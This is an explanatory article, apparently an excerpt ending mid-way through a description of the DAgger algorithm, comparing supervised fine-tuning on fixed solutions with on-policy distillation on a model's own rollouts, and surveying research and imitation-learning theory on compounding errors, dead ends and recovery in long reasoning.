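# Training a language model on its own rollouts or on fixed solutions: compounding errors and dead ends in reasoning

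## What is the difference between training on fixed solutions and training on a model's own attempts?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining on a large amount of text makes the model generally fluent. Developers then train it further for particular abilities, such as solving math or programming problems in many written steps. To teach this kind of reasoning, they can collect correct worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them, or they can let the model attempt the problems itself and have a teacher correct it throughout the text it produces. The model being trained is called the student, and each complete attempt it generates is a rollout. The teacher is whatever the student imitates, which can be a larger model, a program or a person.

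Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy worked solutions. On-policy distillation instead uses a teacher model to correct the model's own rollouts token by token. This method descends from DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm, and is now ordinary practice. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists the developers of Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among its users.

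### Text as a sequence of decisions

The two methods are easiest to compare in the vocabulary that reinforcement-learning researchers use for robots and games. The *state* is everything the model conditions on when it picks the next token, that is, the prompt $x$ plus all the tokens so far. The *action* is the next token. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible next token a probability in each state, with $\theta$ standing for the model's trainable weights. Appending the chosen token produces the next state:

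$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t}).$$

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats generation as a process that stops when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. The reward in this setup is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the whole response. For a mathematics problem, the score is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

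The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of decisions in one attempt. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes $H$ to be the token budget, which is large for reasoning models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Counting each line of working as one decision makes $H$ far smaller, so any claim about how errors grow with the horizon must specify what counts as one decision.

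Text is simpler than robotics in one respect, because the same token in the same state always leads to the same next state, whereas a robot's wheels may slip. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact, together with the single reward at the end, to treat an entire response as one action, which makes the horizon 1. Both descriptions are legitimate. The token-by-token description is better for seeing where an attempt goes wrong, while the whole-response description helps isolate effects unrelated to length.

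A policy also determines which states come up. The student's generations produce a distribution of states $d_\theta$, and the teacher's produce $d_T$. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, stresses that $d_\theta$ moves whenever the policy moves, so training changes which situations a model will later face as well as how it behaves in each one. Training a model to write a number after sound working is also a different update from training it to write the same number after inconsistent working.

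### The same loss on different states

SFT starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with a *gold trace* $y^\star$, a correct solution that somebody or something wrote in advance. The training procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\big).$$

The loss is low when the student gives high probability to every token of the gold trace. The student predicts token $t$ after reading the first $t-1$ tokens of the gold trace, even if it would have written something different, so every training state is a prefix of a correct solution.

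Suppose a problem asks for the cost of six tickets at £14 each with £20 off the total. The fixed solution computes 6 × 14 = 84 and then 84 − 20 = 64. In training, the model practises the subtraction only after the correct product. If it writes 6 × 14 = 74 in use, it is in a state that the fixed solution does not contain, and "84 − 20 = 64" no longer follows naturally. Song and Zheng (2026) observe in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, for mathematical solutions in general, the original solution does not describe how to continue after an incorrect intermediate step.

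So one cannot simply swap rollouts into the SFT formula. The student's states need labels, and a gold trace has none to give. A teacher that can respond to any text does. Let $\pi_T(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the teacher would write token $a$ in state $s$. The imitation loss at a single state is then

$$\ell(s;\theta) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

and the two kinds of training differ in which states they average it over:

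$$L_{\text{offline}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\big[\ell(s;\theta)\big], \qquad L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[\ell(s;\theta)\big].$$

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on the expectation. The offline version is a less noisy form of SFT. SFT uses the one token that the teacher wrote, while $\ell$ uses the teacher's whole distribution. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that the single sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of the full comparison, up to a term that does not involve the student. When a person wrote the gold traces, that person is the teacher, but consulting them about millions of new states would cost too much.

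Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, combine both losses in one formula, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of training text that the student generates. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives training on fixed data, and $\lambda = 1$ gives training on rollouts alone. In the on-policy loss, the weights $\theta$ affect both the student's predictions and the distribution of states it reaches by sampling, so an exact gradient would account for both. Agarwal and colleagues leave out the gradient through sampling to keep training stable and reduce computation. Each update therefore treats the rollouts as fixed data, and the difference from offline training is that new rollouts replace that data as the student changes.

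### Who writes the states, who labels them, and how densely

A developer can choose separately what generates the states, what supplies the training signal in them, and how much signal each attempt yields (the signal's density), though discussions of these methods tend to blur the three choices. Nie separates the source of the states from the source of the signal and treats density as a further question. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, sorts SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation only by the source of the states and the density of the signal. The table below combines the two schemes and includes a row for offline distillation, in which the student matches a teacher model's probabilities on fixed text.

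| Method | States come from | Signal comes from | Feedback per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gold traces | The same gold traces | One target token at each position |
| Offline distillation | Fixed text, often the teacher's | Teacher model | A distribution over tokens at each position |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | Student's rollouts | Answer checker | One verdict at the end |
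| On-policy distillation | Student's rollouts | Teacher model | A score or distribution at each position |

Thinking Machines compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of the game. Offline distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing while a teacher grades each move.

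A right-or-wrong verdict on a model's own attempt provides far less information per token than a fixed solution does. The verdict carries at most one bit, and a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calculates that over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, this comes to no more than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with perhaps 3 bits per token for next-token prediction late in pretraining. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that in post-training, the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens, while the information from a reward does not. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less.

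Dense feedback scores each token by how well it agrees with the teacher, given the text so far. It measures correctness only to the extent that the teacher's own continuations of that text are good. In one example from Thinking Machines, a small student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and fails to account for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but they hardly penalise the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the text before it.

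SFT and reinforcement learning differ in all three columns of the table, so comparing them cannot show what the states contribute. Comparing on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning keeps the source of the states fixed and changes the signal. Comparing offline with on-policy distillation isolates the effect of the states, provided both use the same teacher, kind of label and loss. Much of the literature instead compares on-policy distillation with plain SFT, where the student may gain from richer labels as well as from different states. Zhang's survey notes that a one-token label records only what somebody wrote, while a teacher's distribution also shows which alternatives were plausible and how confident the teacher was.

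The terms are also easy to confuse. Strictly, "on-policy" means that the *current* student generated the states, while "offline" means that the learner works from a fixed collection. Song and Zheng point out that last week's rollouts are off-policy for this week's student, and that having the teacher score them again updates the labels but not the states. Likewise, if the student adds one new token to a prefix the teacher wrote, the prefix is still a state that the teacher generated.

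### Forward and reverse KL

The remaining ingredient is the measure of disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. It is not symmetric, because it averages over outcomes drawn from $P$. If $P$ is the teacher and $Q$ is the student, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the *forward* KL and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the *reverse* KL.

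Take a problem that one can solve by algebra or by trial and error, and suppose that the teacher uses each method half the time while the student uses algebra 99% of the time. With natural logarithms,

$$\text{forward} = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61, \qquad \text{reverse} = 0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

If the teacher instead uses algebra 99% of the time and the student splits evenly, the forward KL falls to 0.64 and the reverse KL rises to 1.61. Forward KL is therefore larger when the student neglects something the teacher does, and reverse KL is larger when the student often does something the teacher almost never does.

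The choice between forward and reverse KL affects the ideal result only when the student cannot copy its teacher exactly, since an exact copy brings both measures to zero. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argue that forward KL pushes a small student to cover every kind of answer the teacher gives, which leads it to put probability on text the teacher would hardly ever write. Reverse KL lets the student settle on the teacher's main kinds of answer and ignore the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward towards reverse KL, and that the best choice depended on the task.

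It is tempting to equate forward KL with fixed data and reverse KL with rollouts. For whole responses the equation holds. The KL between two distributions over complete texts splits into a sum of token-level terms,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

and the average runs over texts that the teacher wrote. Reversing the direction makes it run over the student's. At a single token, however, the direction and the source of the state are independent. The loss $\ell(s;\theta)$ is a forward KL plus a constant, and Agarwal and colleagues apply forward KL to rollouts. Thinking Machines apply reverse KL to rollouts, so setting their method against SFT changes the divergence along with the states.

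### When does the source of the states matter, and why?

How closely a student can match its teacher depends partly on how much of the student a developer trains. Many experiments freeze the original model and train only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the common form, in which the adapter has two small matrices $B$ and $A$ for each original weight matrix $W$. The model then computes with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale.

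The usual argument for training on rollouts is that errors compound. According to Thinking Machines, a student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes drifts further and further from the states it saw in training, and the problem is worst on long sequences. If so, the advantage of rollouts should grow with the horizon $H$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether learning from a teacher's corrections really needs less data than learning from fixed demonstrations, or whether earlier analyses had underrated fixed demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that rollouts help when the student cannot represent what its teacher does. If they are right, rollouts can help even when $H = 1$, and a student that can copy its teacher exactly may gain nothing from them, however long the solution.

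## How does an early mistake turn into a wrong answer?

A wrong step can take a model into a state that its fixed training solutions don't cover. Its chance of still reaching the right answer then depends on whether that answer can be reached from the new state and on what the model tends to do there. A small arithmetic puzzle shows these two factors separately.

### A repairable step and a dead end

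The task is to make 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, using each number once and only the four basic operations. Each step combines two numbers on the board and replaces them with the result. The gold trace computes 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) in three steps: 8 × 3 = 24, then 2 − 1 = 1, then 24 × 1 = 24. A student trained on this trace practises on three boards, {8, 3, 2, 1}, {24, 2, 1} and {24, 1}.

Suppose the student begins with 8 + 3 = 11 instead. The board {11, 2, 1} does not appear in the gold trace, but the puzzle is still solvable, because (11 + 1) × 2 = 24. Only one next step from this board keeps 24 reachable (11 + 1 = 12), but the same is true of the gold trace's board, {24, 2, 1} (2 − 1 = 1). The student is at a disadvantage on {11, 2, 1} because its training covered only the gold trace's board.

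If the student begins with 8 − 3 = 5, no continuation works, since the largest number that 5, 2 and 1 can make is 5 × (2 + 1) = 15. This is a *strict dead end*, a partial solution from which a correct answer is impossible. Even a perfect teacher that took over at {5, 2, 1} would fail, so the useful place to correct the student is one state earlier, when it chooses the first step.

SFT treats the two mistakes alike. Its loss at the first step depends only on the probability of the gold step, so shifting probability from 8 − 3 to 8 + 3 doesn't lower the loss, even though it gives the student a chance of solving the puzzle.

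### Dead ends in text

In text, unlike on the puzzle board, a model can write that a step failed and start again. After "8 − 3 = 5", it can note that 5, 2 and 1 make at most 15, go back to the original four numbers and try 8 × 3. The failed line stays in the state, but the model can still reach the right answer. Many dead ends in written reasoning are therefore *practical* ones, where a correct continuation exists but the model almost never produces it.

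A gold trace that goes straight to the answer never shows this move. It gives the student practice at multiplying 8 by 3 and none at abandoning 8 − 3, so after a failed step the student has to rely on whatever habits it already had. (Developers can also write failed attempts and recoveries into the traces.)

A model can get stuck repeating itself and fail a problem that it could still solve if prompted. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took failed attempts by the reasoning model Qwen3-4B at AIME competition problems, cut each one at ten equally spaced points and generated 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts they display, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but further along the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. In one attempt, the model had got stuck checking the same work over and over. It went back to this loop when the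 researchers inserted an instruction into its own text, but it changed course and found the right answer when they sent the same instruction as a new message from the user.

An attempt can also fail because it runs out of tokens, which explained many of the apparent dead ends in tests by Jeon and colleagues. Their correction method cuts a failed attempt short at a learned point and adds a user message asking for a concise solution. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, the method raised average accuracy on three models by 14 to 30 points over sampling more attempts. With about 24,000 tokens, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models, but the third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept a 7-point advantage.

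Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a starker case in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. They compressed a small model to under three bits per weight, then trained it on fixed text with an uncompressed teacher. On 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, 95% of its attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 27% for the original model, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. On GSM8K, whose word problems need shorter solutions, 32% ran out, compared with 5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the loops to small deviations that accumulate over an attempt. However, compression also makes individual predictions less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar states.

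A model can also commit to an answer too early. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct summary of a solution and deleted the sentences that stated the final answer. They then either left the rest intact or changed that number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They put this text at the start of the model's reasoning, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the intact version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

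Almost all the working in the altered version was sound, so the wrong number itself caused most of the damage. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their accuracies were 95% and 98.7% when corrupted steps led up to a correct answer line. When sound steps led up to a wrong answer line, the models gave that wrong answer 56% and 65% of the time. An experiment that plants a wrong answer therefore measures a model's commitment to that answer as well as its ability to recover from a bad step. On a benchmark by Liao and colleagues that pairs questions with a faulty first step, the eight models tested lost at most 11.4%.

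### Why a small error rate could ruin a long attempt

The simplest argument that long attempts are fragile gives every step the same probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong and lets any wrong step ruin the attempt. Over $H$ steps,

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an attempt of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, one of 100 steps 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half as $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. That gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023 slides, one of which was titled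 "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Under the formula's assumptions, more steps bring more chances to fail, but one mistake does not make another more likely, so errors do not compound in the strong sense. The probability of failure, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, is at most $\varepsilon H$, the expected number of mistakes. The classic bound from imitation learning grows with the square of the horizon because one mistake can lead to others.

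The formula is also easy to misapply, because $\varepsilon$ must count only fatal steps, not every departure from the gold trace. Starting the puzzle with 8 + 3, for example, departs from the trace but isn't fatal. If each token in a 12,000-token attempt counts as one decision, the chance that a given token is fatal can be no more than about 1 in 17,000 for the attempt to succeed half the time. A model that retracts some of its steps can write wrong tokens far more often and still succeed.

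Correction changes the result completely. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each later step. Over a long attempt, the chance of being on track settles near

$$\frac{r}{r+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $r$ at 5%, this is 83%, whether the attempt has 500 steps or 5,000. Without correction, fewer than 1% of the 500-step attempts would succeed. Assuming a constant $r$ is as crude as assuming a constant $\varepsilon$, but the comparison shows that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a long attempt will succeed.

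The chance of an error also depends on position in the attempt. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge every paragraph of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts at competition problems, with people checking the labels. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the attempt. Among the wrong attempts, 43.5% contained exactly one invalid paragraph. A constant error rate would normally spread the failures more evenly. Part of the concentration comes from measuring position as a share of the attempt's length, because wrong attempts ran much longer than correct ones, which makes their errors look earlier. Still, a single error followed by many paragraphs of coherent reasoning from a false premise looks more like a practical dead end than a steady build-up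 of mistakes.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

Researchers were worried that language models would continue from their own errors before reasoning models existed. They used the term *exposure bias* for the mismatch between training a model on reference text and having it generate from its own output. By 2015 they were proposing to expose models to their own outputs during training or to train them by reinforcement learning.

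Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether past errors cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each word in a list. On each turn, they gave the model one of the words, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 more than half of its runs contained an error.

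The researchers then wrote the earlier answers themselves and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The largest models they tested were nearly perfect after an error-free history and still got worse after a faulty one, so the length of the text was not the cause. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model produces likely continuations of its context, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

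Self-conditioning matters because models can correct their mistakes, and an effect of this kind makes them less likely to do so, which lowers $r$ in the formula above. If every error were fatal, self-conditioning would make no difference to the success rate, because the attempt would already be lost.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The history did not include the reasoning from earlier turns, and Sinha and colleagues found no references to the earlier answers in the new reasoning they inspected. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that do not reason in writing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can ignore its past answers. This is limited evidence that it can recover from mistakes, because ignoring past answers is easier than noticing a mistake in the reasoning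 it is currently writing.

### Starting a model from a wrong beginning

Several groups have tested that harder case by making a model continue from flawed reasoning. For each model, *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took one wrong answer to each of ten AIME questions that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15% of each answer and generated 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models attempted the same questions freely, an effect the paper named the "prefix dominance trap". Ten beginnings per model is a small sample, and a beginning taken from a failed attempt may contain a poor plan without any error.

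Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 131 MATH-500 questions. Its accuracy fell from 50.3% with no prefix to 38.3% when it had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts. The model still kept about three quarters of its original accuracy, so most of these beginnings were not dead ends of either kind.

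Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much larger drops in accuracy with more disruptive text. They inserted one of four kinds of text at the start of the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a complete but wrong solution from a weaker model. Accuracy fell in all four cases, by as much as 92% of its original value. When asked, the larger models almost always recognised the unrelated reasoning as unhelpful, but they often continued it when it was presented as their own.

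In 28 of the 30 examined failures that followed a short unrelated opening, the 70-billion-parameter model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29 of the 30, it stopped at least once to re-evaluate, but it checked its steps within the wrong problem and did not go back to the question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution, or after full-length reasoning about an altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

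### When models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They selected 600 mathematics problems that all the models in their study had solved, cut each model's own correct reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and disturbed it there. Some disturbances were a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a problem as robust if at least five were right. The nine models scored close to 100% in most conditions, with the smallest doing worst and early disturbances doing the most harm. After as many as five faulty steps, with the model's own reasoning in between, the two strongest models still had more than 99% accuracy.

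Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "that's not quite right". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its content, much of the hedging disappeared. The original model then continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in fewer than 8% of sentences, and its accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance, including false facts. The researchers changed only the text that the models were continuing, not their training, but the result suggests a risk in training on polished gold traces, which lack the same expressions of doubt.

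Recovery also uses tokens. A faulty step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 20% in seven of the nine models, by 32% in the smallest and by 390% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A model that would eventually have corrected itself can still fail under a tight token limit.

The experiments' results differ largely because the models faced different tasks. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one bad step after sound reasoning, on problems that the models could already solve. Yang and colleagues replaced the whole beginning with foreign text, which in some cases ended in a final answer. The continuing model's ability also matters far more than the source of the beginning. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, the strong model QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it took over disturbed reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model was robust on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B,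 about the same as the 65% it achieved from its own reasoning.

Models probably recover less easily from their own errors than from planted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer in attempts with at least one detected failure. On visual puzzles, reasoning models did so 23% of the time, two to three times as often as ordinary models. On the logic test LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5%. For both types of model, attempts without a detected failure were right 96% to 99% of the time.

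The difference between roughly 24% and 96% overstates the harm the failures did, because models make more mistakes on problems they would have got wrong anyway. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid paragraph before each error and sampled new continuations. In just over 20% of the failed attempts, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so in those cases the error was avoidable and did harm. In the rest, every sampled continuation failed, even though the original error was gone. Many of those problems may have been too hard for the model, in which case the difficulty caused both the error and the wrong answer.

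### Practice at recovering

How well a model recovers also depends on its training. Kim and colleagues collected problems that their model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one wrong attempt and cut it off at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to continue from these partial attempts, rewarding correct final answers. For comparison, they trained other copies from the question alone, either on the same easy problems or on an equal number of harder ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on the 131 test questions, both when it starts from the question alone and when it continues from the first 30% of one of its own earlier attempts.

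| Training | No prefix | After a wrong beginning | After a correct beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Easy problems, from the question | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Harder problems, from the question | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Easy problems, from wrong beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on harder problems improved the model's overall accuracy almost as much as training from wrong beginnings, but it left the model more sensitive to a bad start than before. Training from wrong beginnings therefore taught the model something that general improvement did not. It also made the model more likely to abandon sound reasoning, and the model gained only 12 points from a correct beginning, compared with 20 for the original. The only feedback in this training was whether the final answer was right, so the model had to learn to recover without a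 teacher showing it a better next step. The evidence comes from one small model and only from mathematics.

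## Why did imitation-learning theory predict compounding errors, and how does DAgger limit them?

Imitation-learning researchers studied the effects of early mistakes long before language models wrote long solutions. They trained students, which were robots and game players, to copy teachers, which were people or planning programs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the result behind most later claims about compounding errors. Even if a student copies its teacher almost perfectly in the states the teacher visits, its loss when it acts alone can grow with the square of the number of steps.

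### Where the square comes from

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps. The teacher always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student would choose a different action in the state the teacher reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $H$ steps. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from held-out demonstrations without letting the student act.

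Until its first mistake, the student visits the same states as the teacher. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. If it has made none, it earns what the teacher earns at that step, and otherwise it loses at most 1. Adding up the possible losses gives

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\,\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

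One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the student can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. The derivation allows for the student being wrong at every step after its first mistake, because $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure its error in the states it reaches from there.

A language model samples its tokens, so a student can differ from its teacher without being wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to teachers that sample their actions by using $\varepsilon$ to measure the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over actions.

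They also give an informal picture of the square, in which a student gets completely lost after one mistake. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, its first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;=\; H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

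which is close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$ as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small. With an error rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the student loses about 48 steps on average. Only 9.5% of its attempts contain a mistake, but those attempts lose about half their steps. A student that repaired each mistake at once would lose one step per mistake, or 0.1 steps on average.

| Steps ($H$) | Steps lost if the student never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once | Bound ($H^2\varepsilon$) |
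|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 | 10,000 |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 96 without recovery and by 10 with it. Growth slows at 10,000 steps because most attempts at that length contain a mistake, and an attempt can't lose more steps than it has.

The bound is about twice the loss at 1,000 steps because this student's mistakes are spread evenly over the attempt. If they all fell on the first step, an average error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps would mean a 10% chance of going wrong at the start and losing all 1,000 steps, so the expected loss would be exactly 100 steps.

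A student does not have to get completely lost for the loss to grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger and appeared at a 2011 conference, cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. The expected number of wrong items is

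$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same formula describes a sequence in which one wrong item makes every later item wrong until another mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 items, the formula gives about 47 wrong items, almost as many as for the student that never recovers.

The bound doesn't explain why a student that is nearly perfect on its teacher's states should do so badly elsewhere. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes one mechanism in self-driving cars. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a car trained on human driving can predict the next action very well from the previous one. Relying on the previous action causes almost no errors on the demonstrations. But when the car brakes by mistake, it makes the car brake again, and each mistake leads to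 another. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in language models is similar.

### What a mistake costs if the teacher takes over

To improve on the square, a proof has to use information about what happens after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell do this by imagining that the teacher takes over. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if somebody takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher makes every later choice. The *recoverability* constant $\mu$ is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause under this arrangement:

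$$\mu = \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\;\big[\,Q_t(s,\pi_T(s)) - Q_t(s,a)\,\big],$$

where the maximum covers the states that the student can reach. A small $\mu$ means that the teacher can repair any mistake cheaply.

Now consider a series of mixed attempts. In the first, the teacher makes all the choices. In the next, the student makes the first choice and the teacher makes the rest, and so on until the student makes them all. Neighbouring attempts in the series differ in who acts at one step, so the difference in their expected reward is the cost of the student's choice at that step alone. Summing these differences gives an exact formula for the student's total loss:

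$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_\theta}\big[\,Q_t(s_t,\pi_T(s_t)) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\,\big] \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the student's action and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher in the states the *student* reaches. Each disagreement adds at most $\mu$ to the loss, and the student makes $H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ of them on average. If the teacher can always recover within five steps and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is 0.0001, the loss over 1,000 steps is at most half a step.

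The two results, often quoted as $H^2\varepsilon$ and $\mu H\varepsilon$, use different error rates. The first is measured in the teacher's states and the second, $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$, in the student's own states, where the student may disagree with its teacher far more often. Even if the second rate were ten times the first, a teacher that recovers within five steps would keep the loss to 5 steps, well below the 48 in the table. But ordinary behaviour cloning, the imitation-learning name for offline fine-tuning, does nothing to keep $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ low, whereas DAgger is a procedure for lowering it.

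### DAgger step by step

DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation". Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the student at round $i$. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains an initial student on the demonstrations.
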